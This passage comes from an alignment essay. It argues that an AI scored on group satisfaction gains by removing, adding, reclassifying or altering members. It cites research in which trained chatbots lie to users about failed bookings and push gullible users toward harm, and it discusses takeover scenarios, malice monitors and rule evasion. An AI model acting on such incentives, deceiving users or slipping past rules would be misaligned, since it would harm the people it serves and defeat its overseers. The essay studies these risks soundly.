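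## Why might an AI change the group instead of serving it?

An AI that can create or remove members of the group it serves can improve its results without serving anyone better. The family's assistant built the companion AI because the mother was lonely. If the family had told it to keep the household as satisfied as possible on average, it would have had a second reason to build the companion. A companion that is content with everything raises the average as soon as it counts as family, even if the mother stays as lonely as before.

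### The arithmetic of a changing group

Suppose an AI manages a care home with ten residents. The owners judge it by how satisfied the residents are on the last day of the year, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nine residents are at 0.8. The tenth has constant back pain and is at 0.2, so the average is 0.74.

The AI has three plans. It can pay for a pain specialist, who would bring the tenth resident up to 0.5. It can move him to another home, where he would be in just as much pain. Or it can open a new wing and admit ten cheerful people, who would be at 1.0 there or anywhere else. The table also gives two other measures the owners might have chosen, the total and the worst-off resident's score.

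| What the AI does | Average | Total | Worst-off resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.74 | 7.4 | 0.2 |
| Treats the tenth resident | 0.77 | 7.7 | 0.5 |
| Moves him out | 0.80 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Admits ten cheerful people | 0.87 | 17.4 | 0.2 |

Treatment is the only one of the three plans that makes anybody better off, but it ranks last when the plans are judged by the average. The other two raise the average by changing who is in the group, which is called a composition effect. Moving the tenth resident out raises the average exactly as much as making him as satisfied as the other nine would, which is more than the specialist can do. The move is probably cheaper too. If the specialist costs £30,000 and the move costs £3,000, each hundredth of a point added to the average costs £10,000 through treatment and £500 through the move. An AI trying to raise the average could therefore choose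 the move over treatment without disliking him.

In a group of n people with an average of A, removing someone at x raises the average by (A − x)/(n − 1), so an AI trying to raise the average has a reason to remove anyone below it. Admitting k people at y raises the average by k(y − A)/(n + k), so the AI also has a reason to admit anyone above it. Admitting people can then give it a reason to remove others. When the ten cheerful people arrive, the average rises to 0.87, which puts the nine residents at 0.8 below it. If the AI then moved out all ten original residents, the average would reach 1.0, but the group would include none of the people the AI was looking after at the start of the year.

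An AI that maximizes the total has some reason to keep the tenth resident, because losing him lowers the total by 0.2, but only while the home has spare rooms. If the home is full, giving his room to a cheerful applicant raises the total by 0.8, while treating him raises it by 0.3. Overcrowding the home can also raise the total, so the AI would have a practical reason to bring about Parfit's repugnant conclusion.

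Owners who worry about neglect might instead judge the home by its worst-off resident. The AI then gains nothing by admitting cheerful people and has to attend to the man in pain. But treating him raises the score only to 0.5, while moving him out raises it to 0.8, so the AI would move him out. It would also turn away any applicant likely to be less satisfied than the worst-off resident, so the home would exclude the people who most need care.

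### Four ways to change a group

An AI could change its group by removing members, reclassifying who counts, adding members or altering existing ones. People have used versions of all four on each other. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines how people and governments might use them to manipulate an AI that follows society's values. In its opening example, somebody who wants the AI to adopt one ethical view kills everyone who holds a different view. If the AI counts everyone currently alive, it will find that society agrees with the killer. Removal can also be milder, as when a campaign tells its rivals' supporters the wrong day to vote.

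Baum sorts manipulations by whether they affect standing, measurement or aggregation, and by whether they change the system's design or what happens once it is running. A designer can manipulate standing by writing a membership rule that includes only allies. Once the system is running, someone can kill rivals, which changes who meets the rule without changing the rule itself. For measurement, Baum's examples are loaded questions in the design and forced assimilation afterwards. Gerrymandering manipulates aggregation, and Baum counts every change to aggregation as a change of design.

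Baum points out that killing members may not violate a membership rule. If the rule gives standing to all living adults, people who have been killed no longer have standing, so excluding them is consistent with the rule. The objection to killing them has to come from the law, or from an ethical theory that does not depend on what the group wants. Forbidding every change to the group would not be a good solution, because some changes improve the membership rule. The campaign for women's suffrage did this, and it counts as manipulation under Baum's broad definition.

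Baum warns that a badly designed AI could give people an incentive to kill or recruit others so that their own side wins. If the AI itself maximises the result, the same design gives it an incentive too, but with different victims. The care home's AI doesn't take sides in its residents' arguments, so it would get rid of whoever was hardest to please, whatever they believed.

Reclassifying people may not require any power over them. In Isaac Asimov's short story ". . . That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), robots must protect and obey human beings. Their manufacturer wants to sell them on Earth, where some of the people giving orders will be irresponsible, so it builds a robot called George Ten to learn whose orders deserve obedience. George Ten and an earlier robot, George Nine, decide that an educated, principled and rational person should come before an ignorant and irrational one, and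 that skin colour and physical disability are irrelevant. Then they notice that they are among the most rational and principled persons on the planet and differ from humans only in their bodies. They conclude that they are a superior sort of human being and that their orders should come first.

The robots reach this conclusion without disobeying anyone. The manufacturer would probably have approved of each criterion, and the last step resembles Bostrom and Shulman's principle that it should not matter what a mind runs on. The story shows that a sensible rule for ranking people's orders can include somebody its designers never considered, though we can't infer from it how real machines will behave. Asimov Reviews notes that redefinitions of "human being" also make robots dangerous in *The Naked Sun* and *Foundation and Earth*, though Asimov explored the idea most carefully in this story.

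An AI can add members to the group it serves without changing the wording of its instruction, by making something that fits it. *AI safety as featherless bipeds with broad flat nails* takes its title from a story about Plato, who jokingly defined man as a featherless biped. Diogenes plucked a chicken, brought it to Plato's Academy and announced that it was a man, so the Academy added "with broad flat nails" to the definition. According to the essay, Plato's phrase was really a "sufficient pointer", a description that picks out the right things from those that happen to be around. It worked well in Athens until Diogenes made something new. The Academy's addition excluded plucked chickens, but a powerful AI could make a featherless biped with broad flat nails that was still not human.

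"The user's family" is a pointer of the same kind. The parents might define it as the people who live in the house and treat each other as relatives, which would include the companion AI. Requiring that members be born to a member or married to one would exclude the companion, but the assistant could then encourage the children to have many contented babies. If the parents required an entry in a family register, the assistant might keep the register and could add names to it. Each requirement names a feature that normally goes with being family, and an AI that gains from having more members has a reason to produce that feature even in the absence of a real family relationship.

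*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes the last method, altering members. They imagine an AI with a mild wish to preserve humanity, along with various stranger wishes. It might keep a version of humanity edited to suit its tastes, much as people who love nature might edit out the parasites that eat animals alive. It might instead decide that nearly all living things count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. In another example, it moves everyone's brain into a simulation and leaves them there, and the first people to master the simulation rule the others permanently.

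Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to illustrate the many ways to care about people badly, and they expect real events to go wrong sooner and more strangely. They are also writing about an AI's own tastes, whereas the care home's AI is instructed to serve its residents. That would give it a more direct reason to modify people, because a resident who is easier to please gets a higher score.

### Changing what members want

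An AI can edit people to make them easier to please without changing who belongs to the group. Suppose the care home's AI cannot move anyone in or out. It could still give the tenth resident a drug that made him content with his back pain without reducing it. If it made all ten residents content with whatever happened to them, the average would be 1.0, higher than under any of the three plans. The same ten people live there throughout, so this is not a composition effect. Baum mentions earlier discussions of the problem by Stuart Russell, who writes about "preference engineering", and Iason Gabriel, who writes about poor people who have adapted to poverty by wanting less.

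The difference matters because a safeguard against one kind of change may not prevent the other. A list of the ten residents' names would stop the AI from gaining by admitting cheerful strangers, but the AI would still gain by drugging the people on the list. A ban on influencing anybody's wishes would prevent the drugging, but the AI could still move the tenth resident out.

An AI that has to satisfy people's wishes and can also change those wishes has an underspecified task. If it is told to give people whatever they want, its goal stays the same when it changes what they want. AI safety researchers often argue that a capable AI will protect its goals from change, because it would do less to achieve its current goals if they were replaced. Since changing people's wishes leaves the AI's own goal intact, this gives it no reason to leave those wishes alone. It may even have a reason to steer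 people towards wishes that are simple, stable and easy to satisfy.

Designers could tell the AI to follow the wishes people had before it started work, but those wishes would soon be out of date. Hardly anyone today has a considered opinion about how to live with thousands of copies of a relative, for example. Designers could instead tell it to follow the wishes people would have had without its influence. But an AI that manages much of daily life would struggle to work out what its users would have been like without it, and it would have some freedom to choose a convenient answer. Averaging people's wishes over several decades would slow the drift in those wishes but not stop it.

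A ban on methods that plainly damage people, such as addiction or terror, would be easier to apply. But the AI could still change what people want in many other ways, as parents, teachers and advertisers all do without obvious harm. Forbidding all influence would not make sense either, since almost any useful service changes what people want next. For example, a resident may start asking for trips to the seaside after a specialist relieves their pain.

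If an AI alters a member drastically enough, it becomes hard to say whether it has changed the member's wishes or replaced the member. The AI might first change the tenth resident's attitude to pain, then his temperament, and finally his memories. As in Parfit's series of cases that ends with a replica of Greta Garbo, there is no obvious point at which the man disappears. But somewhere along the way, the AI has arguably removed one resident and admitted another under the same name. This would be quicker with mass-produced minds because, as Baum notes, a single attack could change the values of many of them at once.

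### What the argument assumes

The care home argument depends first on an open description such as "the residents". If the owners had instead judged the AI on ten named people and given 0 to anyone it moved out, moving the tenth resident would lower the average from 0.74 to 0.72, and admitting cheerful people would not change it. Naming the people would not be enough if the owners dropped the tenth resident from the calculation once he had left, because the average would still rise to 0.80.

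The incentive also depends on who judges the AI and when. The ten cheerful people help the AI only because the owners measure satisfaction in December, after it has chosen whom to admit. If the owners instead judged the AI by asking the present residents in June whether they wanted a new wing, the ten could not vote for their own admission. In the settlement, too, the people the AI had created helped to judge the result, so whatever it did counted as right under actualism. Year-end surveys are an ordinary way to judge a service. Without a waiting period like the one suggested for copies, an AI judged this way could gain a lot by starting digital minds just before the survey.

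Finally, the AI needs enough power to change the group. Kraus (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that intelligence is not the same as power. Companies could make it harder for an AI to steal a copy of itself, and laboratories could make it harder to start a pandemic. Cheap language models could check an AI's messages for signs of malice. A superintelligence might also face billions of humans, and perhaps billions of other capable AIs, that did not want it to take over. Its scientific work might go slowly too, since inventing self-copying microscopic factories could be difficult for a mind only moderately better than ours.

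These are good reasons to doubt that an AI could easily kill or redesign the whole of humanity, but they are less reassuring about smaller groups. The care home's AI already handles admissions and transfers, so it can change who lives there by doing its job. It might sincerely recommend in a letter that a man in pain move to a home with better medical facilities, and a monitor looking for malice would probably let the letter through. The power an AI needs therefore varies greatly with the group and the method. Removing someone from "the residents" may only take a change to a database, while removing people from "humanity" might require defeating armies.

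### Would a capable AI know what its owners meant?

Someone who asks an AI to keep a care home's residents satisfied doesn't mean that it should get rid of the unhappy ones. A capable AI would surely understand this, but the usual answer is that greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because knowing what people meant is different from caring about it. If the AI pursued average satisfaction, it could predict that the owners would be horrified and still move an unhappy resident out. Its understanding might only help it argue for the move more convincingly.

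Joe Carlsmith, who has written a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's central argument, accepts that an AI can understand a concept without being motivated by it. But he thinks today's training methods make an AI more likely to be motivated by concepts it understands. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they understand ideas such as helpfulness and honesty early on, which makes those ideas more likely to shape what the models eventually pursue. By contrast, evolution could not give our ancestors the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. Carlsmith adds that anyone who counts an AI's bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence should count its good behaviour there too.

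This makes it less likely, though still possible, that an AI would understand its owners perfectly and ignore them. Carlsmith himself finds it plausible that the motives of present AIs are strange in ways their behaviour has not yet revealed. The disagreement is mostly about how often an AI that understands what its owners want also becomes motivated to do it, and arithmetic about averages can't settle that.

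Yudkowsky and Soares allow that people might one day build an AI that does what they mean. They explain in a footnote to the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement that its goal would have to refer to humanity in particular and to what humans are trying to do. Engineers would not need to list every human desire, but they would have to get the AI to use the right notion of "humanity", which depends on many judgements about what matters. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this far beyond what current training methods can reliably achieve. They think it is even more important that an AI let people correct it when they realise they have made a mistake.

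An AI that cared about its owners' intentions would leave the tenth resident where he was, because the owners clearly never meant it to evict him. But sometimes the owners would have no intention for it to follow. When the parents told the household's assistant to follow "the family's wishes", they may not have had any view about whether a machine could be family. By the time they formed a view, they might have been living with the companion AI for months.

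### Would a little kindness protect the existing members?

An AI might spare people without following their intentions closely if it cared about them a little. Soares discussed this possibility with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who observed that humans give some weight to the wishes of weaker creatures and thought humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to protecting them. Christiano saw no good reason to be confident that AIs would have no kindness, especially since developers train them to behave kindly. One commenter on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. If both figures are about right, even an AI with a thousandth of humanity's kindness would have little reason to kill them.

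Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent. Soares was more pessimistic because he thought most of the many ways to care about weaker creatures' wishes would turn out badly for those creatures. He guessed that humans who met a young alien civilisation would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of simply granting its wishes. Christiano replied that people trying to help usually stop when the creatures they are helping object. Soares thought the creatures might never object, because they could agree to each small change and still end up as something they would have rejected at the start.

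The discussion made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that an AI with more or less random goals would keep humans alive and warp them rather than remove them. That would be little comfort to a group whose AI changed its members slowly enough to get their consent each time.

The kindness Christiano describes is at least directed at the right people, because it favours those who already exist over happier people who might replace them. An AI that maximises an average has no such preference. But very slight kindness would protect people less in the care home than in Christiano's argument. He was considering an AI whose main projects have nothing to do with humans, so it could leave them alive with almost no loss to those projects. In the care home, the residents' satisfaction is the AI's main project, and moving the tenth resident out raises the average by about 8 percent. A concern for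 him worth a millionth of the AI's score would be far too small to outweigh that gain.

### Does a safe AI have to pursue its score so hard?

All this assumes an AI that will do nearly anything to raise a number. Carlsmith agrees that if a very powerful AI pursued slightly mistaken long-term goals as hard as it could, it would probably create a world with almost nothing of value. But he replies that nobody needs to build such an AI. He thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, which includes not resisting shutdown or trying to take control.

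Such an AI would be guided partly by rules about its actions. If it had a rule against lying, it would refuse to lie today even if refusing meant that it would tell five lies later, because the rule applies to what it is about to do, not to the total number of lies in the world. The care home's AI could have a similar rule against moving residents out to improve its results. As long as the rule held, it would not move the tenth resident out to raise the average to 0.80.

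Carlsmith also thinks that arguments for catastrophe often rely on the assumption that misbehaviour has almost no downside for an AI, so any small gain would tempt it. An AI that faces real obstacles may hold back because it is fairly content with what it can achieve legitimately, is averse to the forbidden action, or wants to avoid the consequences of a failed attempt. Most businesses also want AIs that plan at most a few years ahead, and have little use for one that tries to control the whole future.

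This seems the best answer to the argument as it applies to AIs of the next few years, but Carlsmith acknowledges a weakness. Some useful AIs will have to pursue results persistently, so they will always have a reason to get around rules that hinder them. One form of this is called the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour. For example, an AI that may not lie finds a plan that achieves the same thing without lying, and developers are unlikely to anticipate every such plan. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs could hold to such rules, but he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to depend on AIs with strange motives, and more intelligence than any human, to turn down opportunities for power.

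A rule against one way of changing the group's membership leaves many similar ways open, and most of them look innocent. If the care home's AI may not transfer unhappy residents, it can turn away gloomy applicants. It can also put the tenth resident in the noisiest room until he asks to leave, and then grant his request. The AI can't stop admitting and discharging people altogether, because a care home has to do both. A rule would therefore have to depend on the AI's reasons, but a transfer that gets a man better treatment may look exactly like one that only removes him from the average.

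## Have agents been seen changing the groups they serve?

If the unhappy tenth resident leaves the care home and the average rises, the AI may have been seeking that result and pushed him out to get it. Or it may have drifted into it, serving him badly until he gave up, without considering how his leaving would affect the average. A rough way to tell seeking from drift is to arrange things so that the change in the group no longer improves the agent's results. An agent that seeks the change should then stop, while one that drifts should carry on as before. Researchers have produced drift in simulations, and occasionally something closer to seeking. Clearer examples of seeking come from politics and the courts.

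### Users who leave

Companies often retrain a model on data from the people who use it, so anyone who stops using it also stops influencing it. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) simulated two groups of users who relied on a program to sort items into two classes. After each round, the share of each group that left equaled the program's error rate for that group. A thousand new users then joined each group, and the program retrained on data from all current users to minimize its average error.

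The groups start equal in size, and the program serves them about equally well. Then a few chance errors leave one group slightly smaller. The retrained program fits the larger group a little better, so more of the smaller group leave, and the next version fits that group even worse. After 500 rounds, the smaller group supplies almost none of the data.

Average accuracy can hide this completely. If a group's error rate stays at e, its size settles at 1,000/e, where departures equal arrivals. If a program is wrong 20 percent of the time for both groups, each settles at 5,000 users, and the program is right 80 percent of the time. If another program is wrong 2 percent of the time for one group and 50 percent for the other, the groups settle at 50,000 and 2,000, and the program is right about 96 percent of the time across all its users. With groups of equal size, it would be right only 74 percent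 of the time. It looks better than the first program only because most of its users are now in the group it serves well, which is a composition effect like the care home's.

Hashimoto and colleagues proved that even a perfectly fair starting point can be unstable if serving one group slightly better makes the service sufficiently worse for the other. As a remedy, they tested a training method that concentrates on the worst-served examples and doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. They asked people on an online marketplace to type assigned tweets, some in African-American English and others in Standard American English, with the help of an autocomplete program. They then used the 1,000 responses to simulate who would keep using the program. With the new method, the share of African-American English users who stayed rose from 70 to 85 percent, while the share of Standard American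 English users who stayed fell slightly. Because the tweets were assigned, the participants were only standing in for speakers of each dialect.

This is drift, because each round of training takes the present users as given and doesn't reward the program for who will be there next time. Focusing on the worst-served users helps for the same reason. An agent that planned ahead could improve its worst score by driving those users away, as the care home's AI could by moving out the man in pain.

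### Learners that gain from changing their users

A news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by ending up with more predictable readers. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) examined which learning methods would improve in the second way when their designers intended only the first.

The researchers began with tests so simple that a learner with a reason to exploit the situation almost certainly would. In one, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now but raises it by a full point on the next turn. The researchers set the learner to maximize only the current turn's reward, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now to improve its own future circumstances, which its designers did not want.

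Basic learners almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, a common method that trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. A learner that had just cooperated was likely to score well at the next comparison and be copied. No individual learner had become more far-sighted, and the designers had not changed what they rewarded.

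Krueger and colleagues removed the benefit by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every turn, so that another learner collected whatever it had invested. Cooperation fell almost to its original level in most versions of the test, though it sometimes stayed as high as 20 percent. This is roughly what should happen if the benefit was being sought, but the seeking came from the selection among learners, not from any one learner. Cooperation can also arise without selection. Q-learning, another standard method, cooperated most of the time in three runs out of five without it. It tended to repeat its last move, so cooperating and good scores often went together.

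The researchers also built a simulated news service. Readers became more interested in the topic the recommender put at the top, and they used the service more or less often depending on how much they liked what it showed them. Within a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, the readership changed faster, and readers' interests moved further from their starting point. Among recommenders that were right more than 60 percent of the time, those trained with this method also changed their readers more than equally accurate ones trained without it.

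This is weaker evidence of seeking than the simple tests provide. The researchers had built some change into the simulation, so a recommender would have altered its readership whatever it was trying to do. Moving recommenders between environments also did little to reduce the change here. The experiment does show that a routine decision about how to train a system can increase its effect on who uses it, even if the measure of success stays the same.

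### Finding the people who are easiest to please

The recommenders in that simulation were tiny programs. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn good ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing. Some gave good ratings only to sensible advice, while others were easily led and gave them to a chatbot that encouraged them to give in.

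Even when only 2 percent of users were easily led, the model learned to recognise them from background information about them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving the other 98 percent appropriate advice. The result held even without the researchers' descriptions of the vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original because they did not include the kinds of users who triggered the bad behaviour.

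The model sought approval and treated some members of its group differently from others to get it, but it did not seek a different group. Simulated users couldn't leave or bring in their friends, and each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges. The experiments came closest to altering people in a setting where users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

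The researchers' attempts to prevent such behaviour are also relevant to the care home, where a rule against one way of removing people leaves other ways open. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers had a second model screen out harmful conversations before training, the lies stopped, but the chatbot began to talk people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety examples didn't work well, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data.

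When a model trained in the therapy setting wrote out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. So an owner who asked such a model why it had treated someone differently would probably be told that it was for that person's good. The models in these experiments were far smaller than today's leading ones, but the basic problem, that approval is easier to get from some people than from others, doesn't depend on a model's size.

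### Mayors and their voters

James Michael Curley won four elections for mayor of Boston between 1913 and 1945. The city's poor Irish supported him, and richer Protestants of English descent voted against him. When a British officer asked his permission to recruit soldiers in the city during the First World War, Curley told him to take "every damn one of them."

Glaeser and Shleifer (2005), in *The Curley Effect*, argue that Curley wanted his opponents to leave and governed accordingly. He built playgrounds and bathhouses in Irish districts and gave public jobs to his supporters, while the cobblestones of wealthy Beacon Hill fell apart. He also constantly insulted Protestants and announced that "the Anglo-Saxon is a joke".

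Suppose a city has 45,000 voters from the mayor's group and 55,000 from a rival group, and that 90 percent of each group vote for their own candidate. The mayor gets 46 percent and loses. If 20,000 of the rival group move to the suburbs, he gets 55 percent and wins without anyone changing their mind. The voters who remain may well be poorer than before.

Glaeser and Shleifer built a model of a mayor who taxes one group to benefit another and wastes some of the money. The policy gains him votes if it makes enough opponents leave, if people vote strongly along group lines, and if the waste isn't too great. It can leave his own supporters worse off, because they lose employers and taxpayers. In the model, the problem is worse when people can easily move away and when the mayor looks further ahead. Opponents who can leave easily are easier to drive out, and a mayor who expects to run again in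 ten years has longer to benefit from their absence. Economists often expect both conditions to make bad government rarer, the second because leaders who look far ahead have reason to care about the city's prosperity.

Glaeser and Shleifer conjecture that their model explains why New York's Irish mayors of the same period did not copy Curley. New York covered 303 square miles and Boston only 48, so moving out of New York and still commuting to work there was much harder. If they are right, an AI that plans over many years would have the strongest incentive to change its group where members can leave easily, which is far more true of a subscription service or a care home than of humanity.

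Boston's population grew by only 19.5 percent between 1910 and 1950, while that of Massachusetts as a whole grew by 39.3 percent. Curley was not the only cause, since streetcars and cars were also drawing people to the suburbs. Boston last elected a mayor from the old Protestant elite in 1925, but the new electorate still voted against Curley in 1937, 1941, 1949 and 1951. Driving out one group of opponents does little to help a mayor against a rival from his own group, which the model also predicts.

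The motive is much less certain in Glaeser and Shleifer's second example. Coleman Young became the first black mayor of Detroit in 1973, winning by four percentage points in an election that split almost entirely by race. Between 1970 and 1990, the black share of the city's population rose from 43.7 to 75.7 percent, and Young never won so narrowly again. He raised income taxes and cut the police force, but he always said he supported integration. Much of the evidence about his intentions comes from his critics. Car factories were closing, and many white residents were hostile to a black mayor whatever he did. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that they cannot be sure he meant to drive anyone out.

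They are much surer about Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe, who said openly that whites who did not accept the new political order would have to leave. In 2000 he lost a referendum in which many white farmers opposed him. Invaders backed by his party and army then seized 1,500 white-owned farms, and he told the owners they could leave the country. The seizures did little to enrich his supporters, so ordinary redistribution does not easily explain them.

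### Directors who made a new majority

Company directors can change who controls a company in an afternoon, much faster than a mayor can persuade residents to move away. The leading case is *Smith (Howard) Ltd v Ampol Petroleum Ltd* (1974), in which the Privy Council in London heard an appeal from New South Wales about a company called Millers. Ampol and an associated company together owned about 55 percent of Millers, and Ampol offered to buy the rest at $2.27 a share. Howard Smith, a rival, wanted to offer $2.50, but could not succeed while Ampol and its associate refused to sell.

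The directors preferred the higher offer. In July 1972 they issued 4.5 million new shares to Howard Smith, which reduced the majority's holding to 36.6 percent, although no one lost any shares. The directors had the legal power to issue shares, Millers needed money, and the trial judge found that they had not acted for personal gain or to keep their jobs.

The court cancelled the new shares anyway. It applied the proper-purpose test, under which a court decides what a power is for and whether the person who used it was pursuing that purpose. Directors may issue shares to raise money, but Lord Wilberforce said they may not do so "purely for the purpose of destroying an existing majority" or creating a new one, in a passage the Privy Council quoted in *Tianrui (International) Holding Company Ltd v China Shanshui Cement Group Ltd* (2024). A company's constitution lets the directors manage the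 business and the shareholders choose the directors, a division that would mean very little if the directors could also choose the shareholders.

Four Millers directors testified that their only aim was to raise money. The trial judge did not believe them, because the need was not yet critical and Millers normally borrowed when it needed funds. Courts can therefore consider how pressing the stated reason was, as well as what the decision-makers say about it.

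But directors often have a good reason and a bad one at the same time. In the UK Supreme Court case *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015), a board believed that two shareholders, who together held 39 percent of the shares, were secretly cooperating to take control. The company's rules allowed the board to suspend the votes of shareholders who failed to answer questions about their interests. The board found their answers inadequate and suspended both shareholders' votes just before an important meeting. The trial judge found that most of the directors mainly wanted to win the votes at that meeting, although the power existed to help the company get information. The Supreme Court agreed that this was an improper use of the power.

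Lord Sumption, joined by Lord Hodge, proposed asking whether the directors would have made the same decision without the improper purpose. If not, the decision should be set aside, even if the directors also had proper reasons that mattered more to them. This is close to the test for telling seeking from drift, and the case shows how hard it can be to apply. The trial judge thought it "virtually inevitable" that the board would have suspended the votes anyway, to make the shareholders answer. But the company had never argued this, so he did not let it rely on the point.

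A group's members can also approve a change that their directors made improperly. In an earlier English case, *Hogg v Cramphorn*, directors issued shares to block a takeover that they honestly thought would harm the company. The judge found their purpose improper but let a shareholder meeting decide whether to keep the new shares, provided that no one voted with those shares. The decision to admit the new members was therefore left to the existing ones, who approved the issue.

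### An heir by adoption

Someone with no power over a group's membership can also enlarge the group if the law lets them make another person fit its description. Amelia Minary of Kentucky left money in trust for her husband and three sons in her 1932 will. When the last of them died, the remainder would go to "my then surviving heirs", as Kentucky law defined them at that time. Her son Alfred, who had no children, adopted his wife, Myra, as his daughter, which on paper made her Amelia's granddaughter.

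Kentucky law allowed people to adopt adults "with the same legal effect" as children, and a lower court accepted Myra as an heir. In *Minary v. Citizens Fidelity & Trust Company* (1967), the Court of Appeals of Kentucky reversed that decision, based on whom Amelia had meant to benefit. The judges called the adoption "an act of subterfuge" that would cheat the rightful heirs. They held that nobody should be able to adopt an adult to bring that person within an existing will whose maker clearly did not mean to include them.

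The result was hard to predict, because in 1957 the same court had let a wife inherit after another son adopted her following his mother's death. The mother's will in that case left the money to her son's heirs, not her own. The court could have used this difference to reconcile the two cases, but instead it admitted that its earlier decision had defeated that mother's wishes.

The meaning of "heirs" had also changed independently of Alfred. In 1945 the Court of Appeals of Kentucky held that the word did not cover adopted children, but by 1953 it had reversed itself. Amelia's will referred to the law in force when the trust ended, so an adopted child whom the courts would have excluded in 1945 could inherit under it. The judges did not object to this, but they did object to one person using the description to choose an heir for somebody else's money. Alfred was a beneficiary who tried to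 add another, whereas the mayors and the directors were running something on their group's behalf.

### When does the class close?

Amelia's will said when to identify her heirs, but many wills leave money to a class of people, such as "my grandchildren", without giving a date. The executors then can't work out anyone's share while the number of grandchildren may still grow. English and American courts traditionally apply the rule of convenience, which closes the class when its first member becomes entitled to be paid, unless the will shows a different intention.

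Suppose a man leaves £90,000 to "my grandchildren who reach 21", and three grandchildren are alive when the eldest turns 21. The class closes on her birthday, and she gets £30,000. The younger two will get their shares when they reach 21. A grandchild born the following year gets nothing. If that child had been born before the class closed, each share would have been £22,500. The rule lets the eldest have her money without the risk that somebody will ask for part of it back. It does not imply that later grandchildren matter less to the family.

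Closing a class keeps out anyone who tries to join afterwards, but not people who join just before it closes. A relative who adopted an adult the week before the eldest turned 21 would not break the rule of convenience, so a court would need something like the test of intent from Amelia's case to exclude the adopted adult.

A child in the womb when the class closes normally counts as a member if later born alive. Frozen sperm and embryos complicate this rule because a child can now be born years after a parent's death. The law varies by place. California counts such a child as the dead parent's heir only if the parent consented in writing, the person handling the estate received prompt notice, and the pregnancy began within two years of the death certificate. These conditions protect the other heirs from indefinite delay. They also limit what a surviving partner can do, since that partner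 may both decide whether to use the frozen material and gain money from the birth. The company that holds the grandfather's scan is in a similar position if starting another emulation would bring it another paying customer.

### Who could object?

Human agents who tried to change a group usually had opponents able to resist them. Ampol had the money for a trial that lasted 28 days. Amelia's two grandchildren by another son, who stood to lose part of their inheritance, had lawyers. Boston's voters could replace Curley with another Irish politician, and for a time the law stopped him from serving two terms in a row. Directors owe their duties to the company, but in 2024 the Privy Council confirmed that shareholders can themselves sue the company if its directors harm them by issuing shares for an improper purpose. Mugabe went furthest, and he faced much weaker opposition than the others did.

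The users in the simulations had nobody to act for them. People who give up on a speech recogniser rarely know that others with the same accent have also given up, and the company may see only that its average has improved. A capable AI might also be harder to catch than a board of directors, because it could make many small changes that each had a good explanation. But its owners could keep records of its decisions and, unlike a judge examining a director, rerun them with the benefit removed, as Krueger and colleagues did with their learners.

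None of these cases involved an AI creating the people it served. Hashimoto's newcomers arrived at a fixed rate whatever the program did, and Krueger's simulation changed the mix of reader types without adding new types. Curley moved voters around, Millers' directors created new votes, and Alfred created a new legal relationship with a woman who already existed. So the claim that an AI would make contented minds to improve its results still rests on the arithmetic and these partial analogies.

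The analogies are weakest on how to undo the change. The court cancelled Howard Smith's shares, which restored the old majority about five months after the directors had destroyed it, and the Privy Council upheld the decision in 1974. Myra lost a share of a trust fund but was otherwise no worse off than before the adoption. If an assistant created a hundred contented minds so that they would count as family, a judge could refuse them a say in the household but could not restore the original family without ending a hundred lives.

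## Can membership be fixed before the AI acts?

Since no court could undo the creation of a hundred minds, it would be safer to settle who belongs to the group before the AI starts work, in a way that nothing the AI does later can change. The simplest method is a fixed list of everyone who is a member on a certain date. A more ambitious method defines the members by what they could have done before anyone switched the AI on.

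### Scoring a fixed list

Suppose the care home's owners judge their AI only by the average score of the ten people who lived there on 1 January. The AI then gains nothing by admitting cheerful people. It can still gain by moving out the tenth resident, who is in pain and scores 0.2, depending on the score the owners give him after he leaves. If that score is r, the move changes the average by (r − 0.2)/10.

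Dropping him from the calculation has the same effect as scoring him at 0.8, like the other nine, so the AI still gains. Scoring him at 0 removes the gain but would also discourage the AI from sending him to a hospital that could raise his satisfaction to 0.6. The owners would do better to record how satisfied he actually is, wherever he lives. Moving him to a home where he is in just as much pain then changes nothing, treating him adds 0.03, and sending him to the hospital adds 0.04.

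Death is harder to handle, because a dead man has no satisfaction to record. If the owners drop him from the average, his death helps the AI just as the move did. If they score him at 0 forever, the AI has a reason to keep him alive by any means, including treatment he would refuse. If they freeze his score at its last value, his death doesn't change the average, but the AI could drug him into contentment, let him die the next day and keep the high score.

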